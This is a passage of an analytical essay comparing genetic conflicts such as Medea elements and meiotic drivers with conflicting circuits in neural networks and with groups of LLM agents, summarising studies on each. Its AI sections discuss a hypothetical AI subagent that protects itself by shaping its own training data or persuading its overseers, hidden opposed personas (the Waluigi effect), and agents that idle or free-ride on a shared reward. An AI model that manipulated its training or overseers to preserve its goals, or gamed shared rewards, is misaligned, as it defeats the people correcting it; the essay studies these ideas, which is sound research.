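Mothers that replace lost embryos are a simple case. *Invertebrate Post-Segregation Distorters* (Sinkins, 2011) describes the *Medea* elements of flour beetles, which kill embryos that don't inherit them. Suppose a mother with one copy of such an element mates with a male that has none and produces 100 embryos, of which the 50 without the element die. If she can't replace them, she raises 50 carriers, as many as if the element had killed none. If she replaces all of them with embryos that survive, she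 raises 100 carriers.

While the element is rare, half of its copies are in males, where it has no effect. Let c be the fraction of dead embryos that a mother replaces, and let s be any further harm that reduces the fertility of all carriers. The number of copies then changes each generation by a factor of

$$(1-s)\left(1+\frac{c}{2}\right)$$

and the element spreads if s is below c/(2 + c).

| Dead embryos replaced | Carriers raised by the mother | Further harm the element can do and still spread |
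|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% |
| 20% | 60 | 9% |
| 50% | 75 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 33% |

Full replacement thus lets an element spread even if it deprives every carrier of nearly a third of its offspring. (With no replacement, a rare element that does no further harm gains only very slowly, by removing competitors from the population.)

Replacement also weakens selection for a suppressor of the killing. Without replacement, a gene on another chromosome that disarmed the toxin would double the mother's surviving brood. With full replacement, the mother raises 100 young whether or not half of her embryos die, and each of the 100 has the same chance of inheriting that gene. Selection would then favour the suppressor only for preventing the further harm, s. If s is zero, half of the embryos still die, but the mother's output doesn't fall, so the killing is harmless to her in the same sense as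 the grabbing in a colony with a fixed number of offspring.

How often this happens in nature depends on the species. According to *Parental-effect gene-drive elements under partial selfing*, replacement speeds the spread of a *Medea* element when animals mate with others, but is unlikely to matter in *Caenorhabditis* worms. Some elements that pass only through the mother kill sons, which could not have passed them on anyway. These elements can spread if the deaths free resources for the sons' sisters, according to *Early-acting inbreeding depression can evolve as an inbreeding avoidance mechanism*. Embryo killers should therefore be more common where siblings compete for food or their mother's care.

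Even without replacement, only large harm can stop a maternal-effect killer that is already common. *Unbalanced selection* makes this point about the ant *Formica selysi*, in which a block of linked genes that influences how many queens a colony has also kills offspring that don't inherit it. In the model, the killing favours this block so strongly that the alternative version's survival is hard to explain.

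### Mice that mate with several partners

Mating habits may largely determine how much harm the t-haplotype can do. A male with one copy has many damaged sperm, but if he is a female's only mate, he usually has enough undamaged sperm to fertilise her eggs. If she also mates with a normal male, the two males' sperm compete. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* reports that t-carrying males then fail to fertilise the eggs 87% of the time.

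These figures allow a rough estimate of how much multiple mating the t-haplotype can persist under. When a female mates only with a carrier, he passes the t-haplotype to 90% of her litter, compared with 50% for an ordinary chromosome. When she also mates with a normal male, the carrier fathers about 13% of her young, so about 12% inherit the t-haplotype from him. A normal male in his place would father half the litter and pass a given chromosome to 25%. The t-haplotype's gain from single mating and its loss from double mating cancel out when about 60% of females mate with two males. This fits well with the more detailed prediction cited in the same paper, that the t-haplotype will die out locally when 50–70% of females mate with more than one male.

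In the wild population studied, the t-haplotype disappeared in less than a decade. Selection against the carriers was enough to remove it without a suppressor once their sperm had to compete. This supports the first claim in that population, but not in places where most females have a single mate. There, the same driver can be a lasting burden.

Close inbreeding can have a similar effect. The *wtf* drivers of fission yeast poison the spores that don't inherit them, so they gain nothing when both parents carry the same driver and every spore inherits it. In *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers*, Lopez Hernandez and colleagues measured how often different natural strains mate with outsiders, then tracked the drivers in models and evolving populations. The drivers spread faster when outcrossing was more common, and inbreeding could remove drivers that were linked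 to harmful genes.

A driver may also evolve to change the conditions it meets. *Selfish migrants* argues that selection can favour a driver that makes its carriers more likely to disperse. In mice, for example, dispersal could take the t-haplotype from places where it is common to places where it is rare.

### Conflicts that an organism can live with

Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, try to explain why organisms function well despite these conflicts. They distinguish selfish elements that distort their own transmission from those that distort a trait, and argue that an element's own strategy often limits its success. For example, if the embryos it kills are not replaced, any further harm stops the embryo killer from spreading while it is rare. Two other limits are the alignment of fitness, because most genes gain when their carrier has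 more offspring, and enforcement by the rest of the organism.

On this account, an organism can live with an unsuppressed conflict if the selfish element depends on the organism enough to keep the damage limited. This dependence protects the organism less than suppression would, and ecological conditions can remove that protection. An element depends less on its carrier if it spreads to new hosts on its own or if its victims are quickly replaced.

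Patten and colleagues also call for quantitative measures of internal conflict and of organismality, meaning how far a living thing qualifies as an organism. The multilevel Price equation isn't enough for this, because it misses some selfish elements when it separates selection within wholes from selection among wholes. One example is a selfish paternal gene in a fetus. Half of the fetus's future offspring will inherit the gene, which is a fair share, so the term for selection within wholes is zero even while the gene damages the body.

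A useful measure would also have to separate damage to an organism's form from damage to its fitness. In the tug-of-war at λ = 0.1 and q = 0, the fetus takes exactly the share that most of its genes would favour, yet it loses 0.044 of its fitness. An unsuppressed *Dox* gene, by contrast, skews the sex ratio heavily but does the rest of the genome little harm until males become scarce. Biologists would therefore rank *Dox* as the greater threat if they measured only how far each trait had moved, but the tug-of-war if they measured only lost fitness.

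An organism's design affects how far such damage spreads. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (2023) studies this with Fisher's geometric model, which treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. A mutation that helps one side in a conflict may also push other traits away from their best values. The paper finds that modular design, in which each mutation affects fewer traits, greatly reduces the harm from conflict.

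Kennedy and Higginson's model suggests that escalation could cancel much of the benefit of modular design. If modular design makes escalation safer, it lowers λ, and both sides may respond by escalating further. A truly separate module would avoid this, because even extreme escalation would then do almost no damage. The outcome in real bodies depends on how completely the modules are separated and on whether escalation has a limit.

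In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, Patten argues that internal conflicts can also help break up a collective into its parts. If this happens often, the organisms alive today make selection seem better at controlling conflict than it is, because the collectives that failed to control theirs are no longer there to study.

### Conflict that reappears in hybrids

Crosses that separate a hidden distorter from its suppressor can also show the suppressor's function. The fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has many copies of a gene called *Stellate* on its X chromosome and many copies of a suppressor on its Y. According to Presgraves and colleagues, males with both or neither are fertile, but males with *Stellate* and no suppressor are sterile.

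The suppressor is therefore essential only because of the gene it suppresses, as with the toxin and antidote in worms. In 1992 Laurence Hurst suggested, based mainly on how the genes were arranged, that *Stellate* was the relic of an old driver. Experiments have since confirmed that *Stellate* biases the sex ratio when enough copies are active.

Hybrids can suffer even when neither parent population has a suppressor. Some fungi have drivers that make a poison, which reaches all the spores, and an antidote, which stays in the spores that inherit the driver. If every member of a population has the same driver, every spore has the antidote and none die. If two such populations cross and their different drivers sit at the same position on a chromosome, each spore inherits only one antidote and the other driver's poison kills it. If the drivers are on different chromosomes, a quarter of the spores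 inherit both antidotes and survive. With six drivers on separate chromosomes, only one spore in 64 would survive.

Presgraves and colleagues report devastating effects of this kind in crosses of *Neurospora* fungi and the worm *Caenorhabditis tropicalis*. But many hybrids do badly simply because genes that evolved apart no longer work well together. A failed cross is evidence of an old conflict only if researchers can trace the failure to a driver, as they did in these cases.

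Suppressing a conflict can also use up defences that a cell needs elsewhere. In *D. melanogaster*, the small RNAs that silence *Stellate* dominate the supply of piRNAs, which also protect the fly against mobile DNA. If cells can silence only so much at once, tighter control of *Stellate* may leave mobile DNA more active. A change in the gene *trailblazer*, found only in this species, altered the regulation of two piRNA proteins, and Presgraves and colleagues cite evidence that it evolved in response to the conflict over *Stellate*. Selection appears to have strengthened the fly's defences without removing the conflict.

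Many more conflicts probably exist than biologists have found. *Drosophila* species have more than 20 known drivers on their sex chromosomes but only one on the other chromosomes. Sex chromosomes offer drivers better opportunities, which explains part of the difference, but a brood of almost all daughters is also much easier to notice than a gene that reaches 70% of an otherwise normal brood.

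## The argument applied to the parts of a single AI system

Renshaw-Whitman calls the biology in his account of policing "an elaborate metaphor for neural networks" and wants the account to apply to the circuits in Claude, Anthropic's language model. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and a circuit is a group of weights that together do some recognisable job. The argument applies to a neural network only if the network is the whole, its circuits or goals are the subunits, and training acts on them roughly as selection does.

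### An AI as a coalition

Richard Ngo, who supervised the essay, describes one way of dividing up an AI in *The coalitional frame*. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Each of the AI's goals behaves like a subagent, which pursues its own interests, takes account of its situation and tries to preserve itself.
2. The AI also has a higher-level goal of making its other goals simpler and more consistent. Bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how the others change.
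3. Outside incentives don't dominate the AI's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

Ngo raises an objection to each assumption. The first is plausible for something as broad as a worldview, but much less so for low-level parts. The second fails if training rewrites the goals regardless of any "agreement" among them. He replies that a capable AI could influence its own training by selecting the data, controlling what it tries or thinks about, or persuading the people in charge. The third leaves open what would enforce an agreement once one subagent had become much more capable than the others. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones. He calls all of this speculative.

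He infers that a subagent that shared human aims might police the others by threat, gaining influence over them because it could warn people about them, even if it never did. But like a honeybee worker, it might use that power against anything that reduced its own share, whether or not the whole suffered.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, observes that agents often contain other agents, as companies contain departments and departments contain people. He calls this hierarchical agency and wants a mathematical theory of it that would do what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. No such theory exists yet, but he wants it to describe a company and its employees with the same type of mathematical object, allow them to hold different beliefs, and express one level's goals about another, such as a company's aim of having more loyal staff. Ideally, it would also distinguish a whole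 that treats its parts well from one that merely silences them.

### Disagreements that training can't detect

Renshaw-Whitman leaves the mathematical link to neural networks for later posts, but a minimal version is easy to give. Training scores the network's errors with a single number, the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If two parts of the network disagree in a way that doesn't affect the loss, gradient descent doesn't push them to agree.

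Suppose that two components contribute a and b to an output that should equal 1. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2$$

and its gradient is the same for both components:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a+b-1$$

The gradient is zero whenever a and b add up to 1, so 4.5 and −3.5 are as good as 0.5 and 0.5. Both components always receive the same update, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 5 and −3, training lowers each by 0.5 and stops, leaving their disagreement at 8.

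Developers often use weight decay, a kind of regularisation that penalises large weights. Here it would add λ(a² + b²)/2 to the loss, making a = b = 1/(2 + λ) the only solution. With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the error in the output halves about every three steps, while the disagreement halves about every 700 steps. A network can therefore give good answers long before its parts stop opposing one another.

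Weight decay is a crude form of policing, because it shrinks useful contributions along with wasteful ones. With λ = 0.01 the final output is 0.995, close to the correct 1, but with λ = 1 it is only 0.67. Stricter policing therefore makes the output less accurate, as the third claim requires. But the developer sets λ, and training can't lower it. Anything like selection against strictness happens only when developers compare models trained with different penalties and keep the best.

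Unreliable parts also make cancellation harmful. If each component's contribution varies at random by 1% of its size, the output varies by about 0.007 when both components are 0.5, and by 0.057 when they are 4.5 and −3.5. On average, this variation adds as much to the loss as weight decay with λ = 0.0001, so training would halve the disagreement about every 70,000 steps. Similarly, strong opposing genes in a fetus may become dangerous if one fails by accident.

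The disagreement can also matter on inputs unlike those in training. Suppose the first component responds to one feature of the input and the second to another, and the two features always occurred together in training. On a new input with only the first feature, the output is 4.5 instead of 1. Crosses between fly species expose hidden distorters in much the same way. In both cases, good behaviour under familiar conditions doesn't show whether the parts agree or merely cancel each other out.

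### Evolution and gradient descent compared

The correspondence between evolution and training holds better at some points than at others.

| Evolution | Closest counterpart in training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Carrying weights over to the next step | Only one network exists, and it has no rivals |
| Fitness | Low loss | Circuits have no separate score of their own |
| Population size | Number of training examples | Chance can't permanently eliminate a weight |
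| Chance | Random choice of examples | Developers can reduce it |
| Suppression | Weight decay, or one circuit cancelling another | Weight decay comes from outside the network |
| Cost of suppression | Useful computation lost | Training can't adjust the penalty |

The lack of rivals matters less than it might seem. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that randomly mutates a network's weights and keeps or rejects each mutation based on its effect on the loss. They proved that, for very small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. The correspondence also appeared in simulations with larger mutations.

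However, that result concerns selection on the whole network. A conflict between levels also requires a process by which subunits gain at the whole's expense. For a distorter, that process is biased transmission. Ordinary gradient descent has no equivalent. It changes every weight according to the effect on the same loss, so a circuit can't spread by making the network worse. In this respect circuits resemble the cells of a clone, which may get in one another's way without having opposed interests. Ngo's scenario, in which part of an AI influences the training data to protect itself, would be an exception, because that part would affect its own survival by a route other than the loss.

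Another objection to the comparison comes from *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, which discusses whether training tends to produce networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. It says that training changes many weights at once, while natural selection "can only change one thing at a time", and infers that changes to a network need not each be useful on their own. Both claims seem too strong, because a sexual population carries many genetic variants at once, and gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that would, by itself, reduce the loss on the current examples. The more important difference is that gradient descent corrects each weight separately at every step, while selection acts on an organism's total number of offspring, to which thousands of variants contribute.

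*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post, accepts that evolution and AI training can both produce values that are useful for a time and later turn out to be misaligned. But it argues that their mechanisms differ enough to limit which misaligned values each could produce. For example, it says that there are technical reasons why genes built explicit reward circuits into the brain, and that those reasons don't apply to neural networks.

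The noise floor also works differently. Suppose that a weight's gradient has an average of g and varies between examples with a standard deviation of σ. Over n examples, the consistent part adds up to ng and the random part to about σ√n, so the consistent part is larger when

$$\frac{|g|}{\sigma} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After a billion examples, a gradient 1/31,600 as large as the random variation is enough for training to act on, provided it keeps pointing the same way. In a population, a slight advantage can accumulate only until chance eliminates one of the variants. In a network, a weight that chance has pushed to zero can grow again, so the gradient needed keeps getting smaller as training continues. Slightly harmful conflicts should therefore be less likely to survive in a network than in a genome. The conflicts most likely to survive are those that don't affect the loss.

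Evidence that training produces subagents is thin. Renshaw-Whitman cites *Selection processes for subagents*, which offers self-described "rough thoughts" on which kinds of training might favour them. He also suggests that policing in a language model might consist of circuits that detect anomalies or exert a kind of executive control. Training would favour such circuits if they reduced the loss, whether or not they reduced conflict.

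### Subagents as probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give the coalition idea an exact form. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. They define a subagent as one such set of probabilities, P_i, and they score an outcome for that subagent by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome. The whole combines its subagents by multiplication:

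$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights β_i, which add up to 1, set each subagent's influence, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they also add up to 1. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities at its last step.

A subagent benefits from the coalition if its expected score is higher under the whole's probabilities than under its own. An example with two equally weighted subagents and three possible answers shows how both can benefit.

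| Answer | First subagent | Second subagent | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 70% | 95.3% |
| Y | 29.9% | 0.1% | 2.35% |
| Z | 0.1% | 29.9% | 2.35% |

Each subagent nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the whole settles on the answer they both prefer. Each subagent's expected score rises from −0.62 to −0.53. But if each gave 1% instead of 0.1% to its least favoured answer and 29% to its second choice, both scores would fall from −0.65 to −0.70.

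Lee and colleagues prove that no coalition can make all its members better off if only two outcomes are possible, or if the whole averages the members' probabilities. Some coalitions can if there are three or more outcomes and the whole multiplies the members' probabilities. For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits every member, and a coalition that benefits a subagent may still harm the smaller subagents within that subagent.

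Lee and colleagues also prove that any whole can be divided into any number of distinct subagents, because the subagents' differences can cancel out. If one of two equally weighted subagents raises an answer's logit by some amount and the other lowers it by the same amount, the whole's probabilities stay the same however large that amount is. The output therefore can't show which subagents a network contains, or how strongly they disagree. Lee and colleagues say that their subagents need not correspond to any circuit in a real model. Training also takes no account of the subagents' scores, so it wouldn't favour a division just because every subagent benefits from it.

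The framework may explain the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game hero Luigi, in which training a model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier for users to elicit the opposite behaviour. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful persona but must keep the model's output close to what it was before, as developers often require to preserve its abilities. Something must then offset the helpful persona's extra influence. If the personas that resemble it lose no weight, an opposed persona has to gain some, and this opposition is hidden because the output changes little.

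According to a second theorem, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the good persona alone, for the same small change to the model. Policing would then work better once the conflict was exposed. Both theorems assume, without showing, that a model contains such personas, and both use approximations that hold only for small changes.

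### Opposed circuits in trained models

Researchers have found parts of real networks that push an output in opposite directions. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Wang gave puzzles to three small models from the Pythia family. In each puzzle, the model saw four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the numbers add up to more than 7", and had to label a fifth pair. Wang used two types of rule, which made six combinations of model and task.

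In all six combinations of model and rule type, some heads supported the right answer ("writers") and others opposed it ("cancellers"). Wang identified them on one set of prompts, then switched them off on 500 others and measured how strongly the model favoured the right label over the wrong one, as the natural logarithm of their probability ratio. In the smallest model, on one type of rule, this preference fell by 0.25 with the writers off, rose by 0.29 with the cancellers off, and hardly changed with both off. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy in that case from 54.6% to 61.4%, and the gains across the six combinations ranged from 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

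This looks like a harmful conflict that training failed to suppress, but the cancellers do their harm on number puzzles, whereas Pythia learned to predict ordinary text. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when Wang asked for antonyms. Earlier work that Wang cites found heads that tone down words which other parts of a model predict too strongly, making the model's probabilities more accurate overall. Some cancellers may therefore be a form of policing that goes wrong on an unusual task. Switching them off and measuring the loss on the kind of text the model trained on would test this. If the loss rises, the cancellers are useful. If it stays the same, training has left a harmless conflict in place, and if it falls, a harmful one.

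Opposition can also reflect an ambiguity in the task. When a prompt contradicts a fact that a model has learned, the model can follow either the prompt or its memory. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that a few attention heads strongly promoted the prompt's version, and that two heads supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total push against it. Neither side is always right, because a model should follow the text when reading fiction but not when checking facts.

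In other cases, opposed parts work together. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of heads that attend to the same speech but push the output in opposite directions. Suppose one head puts 60% of its attention on the relevant sounds and 40% on noise, while its partner puts 20% on the relevant sounds and 80% on noise. Subtracting half of the second from the first leaves 50% on the relevant sounds and nothing on the noise. Someone who looked only at the direction of the outputs would mistake this for a conflict. The paper cautions that opposed outputs alone don't prove that such a subtraction happens.

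In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which a conflict between two strategies barely shows during training. They trained a small two-layer network on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters and a third that it had to label. The third was always the same character as one of the first two, though usually in a different handwriting sample. The network could find the matching character and copy its label, or it could remember which label the character had always had and pick that one out of the two in the sequence. Both strategies gave the same answer on the training data.

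Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels so that following the sequence and relying on memory gave opposite answers, which showed which strategy the network was using. Early in training it followed the sequence, and later its memory. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. A developer who tested the network only on sequences like those in training would have seen little sign that its behaviour on swapped labels was reversing.

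These competitors also depended on each other. Both used the same heads in the second layer, and the early strategy could emerge only because the later one was slowly developing alongside it. When the researchers made the matching character an identical image, the early strategy persisted. This suggests the memory strategy had originally won because it had some advantage in fitting the data, so training may favour one of two strategies even when they look equivalent.

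### Are the parts agents?

Parts of a network can compete without being anything like agents. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The networks began with many circular representations of the numbers and ended with a few. Those with strong initial signals and gradients were most likely to survive. Equations inspired by models of competing species described the process well, though it would be odd to attribute goals to these representations.

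Kulveit expects that the first human-level AI can reasonably be modelled as a composite, much as a human mind can. He adds that this description can hold however powerful the parts are relative to the whole. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is an agent made of agents, though not a particularly strong one. A commenter argued that treating a human mind as several agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and isn't very useful. The commenter expects the first human-level AIs to have components with different abilities and tendencies, none of them particularly agent-like. Kulveit's point about power doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't show that calling a network's components agents helps anyone predict what the network will do.

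A critic of Ngo's version objects that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends, and that a simple chess program plays well without subagents. Ngo accepts that the division stops at parts with narrow jobs, such as recognising shapes. The critic also expects strong optimisation to turn subagents into mere gears, much as the Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms that works so smoothly that people take it for a jellyfish. Ngo thinks disagreement stays useful even in very capable systems, because a subagent may have good reason to expect a plan to fail even when it can't fault the plan in the planner's own terms.

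The claim about policing doesn't depend on most of this. Genes have no goals either, and a distorter needs only a way to persist or spread while it harms its carrier. Researchers could look for the same thing in a network by finding a circuit whose removal lowers the training loss, then continuing training to see what happens to it. Ordinary gradient descent should usually shrink such a circuit, or at least change it until it stops doing harm. A circuit that kept growing and kept raising the loss would be the closest thing to a selfish gene yet found in an AI.

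## The argument applied to groups of AI agents

Developers increasingly run large language models (LLMs) as agents, which act over many steps and usually have tools. Several agents often work on one task or share a resource. The group is then the whole and the agents are its subunits. Agents have no offspring, so something else has to serve the function of selection.

Developers can train a team on a shared reward, which adjusts every agent according to the team's performance. They can also try several combinations of models, roles and instructions and keep the best. Either way, they judge the team as a unit, much as Muir did when he selected whole cages of hens for breeding. Users, by contrast, tend to choose whichever assistant does best for them, and agents may copy the strategies of more successful agents. Both processes can therefore favour an agent that benefits itself while harming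 the group.

### An idle agent on a successful team

Suppose three agents share a task that succeeds if any two of them do their part, and each agent receives the team's reward of 10. An agent that works uses computing time worth 0.5. If the third agent conflicts with the other two, it uses 0.5 itself and doubles the computing time each of them needs.

| Third agent's behaviour | Reward to every agent | Team's reward after computing costs |
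|---|---|---|
| Works | 10 | 8.5 |
| Idles | 10 | 9.0 |
| Quarrels, but the task succeeds | 10 | 7.5 |
| Quarrels, and the task fails | 0 | −2.5 |

The shared reward is the same in the first three rows, so training doesn't correct the third agent for idling or quarrelling as long as the task gets done. The agent's habits may drift, because it is rewarded for successes it didn't contribute to. If the developers lower the reward as the agents use more computing power, training discourages quarrelling but favours idling over work. That is the right result for this team, since the third agent's work adds nothing.

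A third worker adds something if the other two sometimes fail. When each working agent succeeds 95% of the time, the third raises the team's success rate from 90% to 99%. That gain is worth 0.9, which justifies the 0.5 its work uses up. When each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the third worker is worth only 0.02. Reliable teammates therefore remove most of the selection pressure on an idle agent, and after idling for a long time it may be useless when a teammate does fail.

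A shared reward fits the second claim well, because it doesn't penalise conflicts that don't change the score. It supports the third claim only if policing uses up something that counts towards the score.

### Groups without police

Selection on individual agents leads to a very different result. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) for strategies in three games. They told the models to put either the group's welfare first ("Collective" strategies) or their own ("Selfish" strategies). Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program that played in its place, which made groups of up to 256 agents practical. The programs could see how many agents had cooperated in the previous round, but couldn't communicate or punish anyone.

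Each game lasted 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, an agent either keeps 1 or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the agents.
- In the threshold game, an agent either keeps 1 or gives it up. If at least half the agents give it up, everybody receives 2.
- In the resource game, agents harvest a stock that regrows. An agent can take a restrained share or twice as much, and if all of them take double at once, the stock is gone for good.

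The models differed in how many Collective strategies a group needed to do well. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%, whereas Gemini's did fairly well even when all were Selfish. In the resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they reached only half the possible welfare even when all were Collective.

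Willis and colleagues then let a simulated population of 512 users evolve. Each user had an assistant, defined by its model and attitude. After every four games, each user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and was somewhat more likely to copy that user's choice of assistant if it had earned more. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

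| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In large groups, selfish assistants took over and did serious harm. In the threshold game, evolved groups of 64 did no better than a group in which nobody ever contributed, which would score 24%. The first claim fails here because users copy individually successful assistants, and no selection among groups is strong enough to stop the selfish ones from spreading.

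Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Random groups of four differ more in their make-up than random groups of 64, so a few consist entirely of Collective agents and do very well. That can't fully explain the results in the public goods game, though, because a contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four, so an agent that always contributed would still lose to one that never did. Many of the programs contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of four, a single free-rider can therefore set off a collapse in contributions and lose more than it gained, while in a group of 64 it hardly changes the number of contributors. The collapse is a crude form of policing, but it punishes the cooperators too.

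Willis and colleagues used small, cheap versions of the models, set to do little reasoning. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, although larger groups carried more risk throughout.

### Too much cooperation

The threshold game includes a kind of free-riding that does the group no harm. With four agents, the group needs two contributors.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
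|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

If all four contribute, the group gains when one stops, and gains again when a second does. Police that forced everyone to contribute would reduce the total from 10 to 8, before counting enforcement costs. Police that secured exactly two contributors would do best. The two contributors wouldn't press for anything stricter, since they get 2 each whether or not the others join.

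Collective strategies nevertheless tended to contribute too much in this game, and Willis and colleagues think this leaves a population open to invasion by selfish ones. When a group has more contributors than it needs, a free-rider earns an extra 1 without endangering the benefit, so users copy it. They keep copying it even after the surplus of contributors is gone. An agent gains from contributing only when its contribution is decisive. In a group of four, this requires exactly one of the other three to contribute, which happens at most 44% of the time if they choose independently. Contributing then brings in at most 0.89 on average, less than the 1 the agent gives up. In a group of 64, an agent is decisive at most about 10% of the time.

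Harmless free-riding can therefore grow into harmful free-riding, because the same gain drives both. If a group starts policing only after free-riding has done measurable damage, its members might already be mostly selfish.

### Crowding a shared resource

Whether a behaviour harms the group can also depend on how much of a resource is available. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each agent used a very small language model to forecast the next round's demand from recent numbers, and followed or defied the forecast to some degree. If too many agents tried to use the resource at once, the system overloaded and those that had held back scored a point. Otherwise, those that had used it scored a point.

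Johnson compared populations with and without three features: different models, learning from rewards, and grouping, in which agents with similar habits join the same "tribe". When there was room for fewer than half the agents, the simplest population overloaded least. When there was room for more than about 60% of them, populations with varied, learning agents brought overload close to zero. The effect of grouping also reversed as room increased. In runs with 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them, and increased it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

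Johnson attributes the change to the size of the tribes. Seven agents typically split into two opposed tribes of three and one loner. Demand then varies less than it would if all seven moved together, which helps when room is scarce. When there is plenty of room, the split stops the agents from filling it. A fixed rule against forming tribes would thus be useful when there is plenty of room but too strict when room is scarce.

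The title claims more than the experiment supports. Johnson set the simplest agents to try at random, without forecasting, with a probability equal to the share of places available, so they had the right average demand built in. The main experiment also did not compare more capable models with less capable ones. For that comparison, Johnson cites a check by Mori and colleagues, in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and the larger models did worse.

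Johnson also reports that when there was room for only one agent, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time, while the system overloaded 92% of the time. The winners probably did not cause the overloads they benefited from. The scoring rewards agents for staying away from an overloaded resource, and with so little room, an agent that follows its forecast mostly stays away.

### Agents that can punish one another

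In experiments with people, the chance to punish free-riders usually increases cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave LLM agents the same chance in a 15-round public goods game with seven players. Each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that didn't, and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Punishing cost the punisher one token and the target three. Rewarding moved one token from the giver to the receiver.

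Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if all agents contribute fully, and 40 if none contribute. Rewards don't change the group's total, so average contributions determine what the group would have earned without punishment. Subtracting the actual payoff from that figure gives the amount that punishment destroyed.

| Model | Average contribution | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff | Lost to punishment |
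|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.23 | 48.07 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 51.23 | 46.83 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 48.93 | 41.40 | 7.53 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 43.23 | 39.83 | 3.40 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 47.54 | 36.95 | 10.59 |

Agents running GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned the most of the models tested. Llama agents contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o agents, which was worth 3 tokens to each agent, but they lost 4.24 more tokens to punishment. The o3-mini agents lost so much to punishment that they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, though this result comes from a single run.

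The table shows that policing can destroy more value than it protects, but it doesn't establish that stricter policing caused the lower earnings. Each model's agents chose how much to punish, and they might have contributed less without any punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these models in early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), an unreviewed draft, provides a more controlled comparison. Groups of four agents, run on six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, played ten rounds with or without a punishment stage. Punishment reduced contributions in the final round at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20, or 3% to 20% of what the agents contributed without it. In comparable experiments with people, it increased them by about 12 tokens.

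Part of the problem was that agents often punished the wrong targets. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received clearly more punishment, and in two of these the pattern appeared in the first round, when it couldn't have been retaliation. The largest model did mostly punish low contributors. If Teo's measure counts punishment points, an agent that withheld a token lost about 0.75 tokens to punishment and saved only 0.6. Contributions still fell slightly, so the agents apparently didn't adjust to the penalties. Teo likewise concludes that these models settle on a fixed level of play and don't revise it from round to round.

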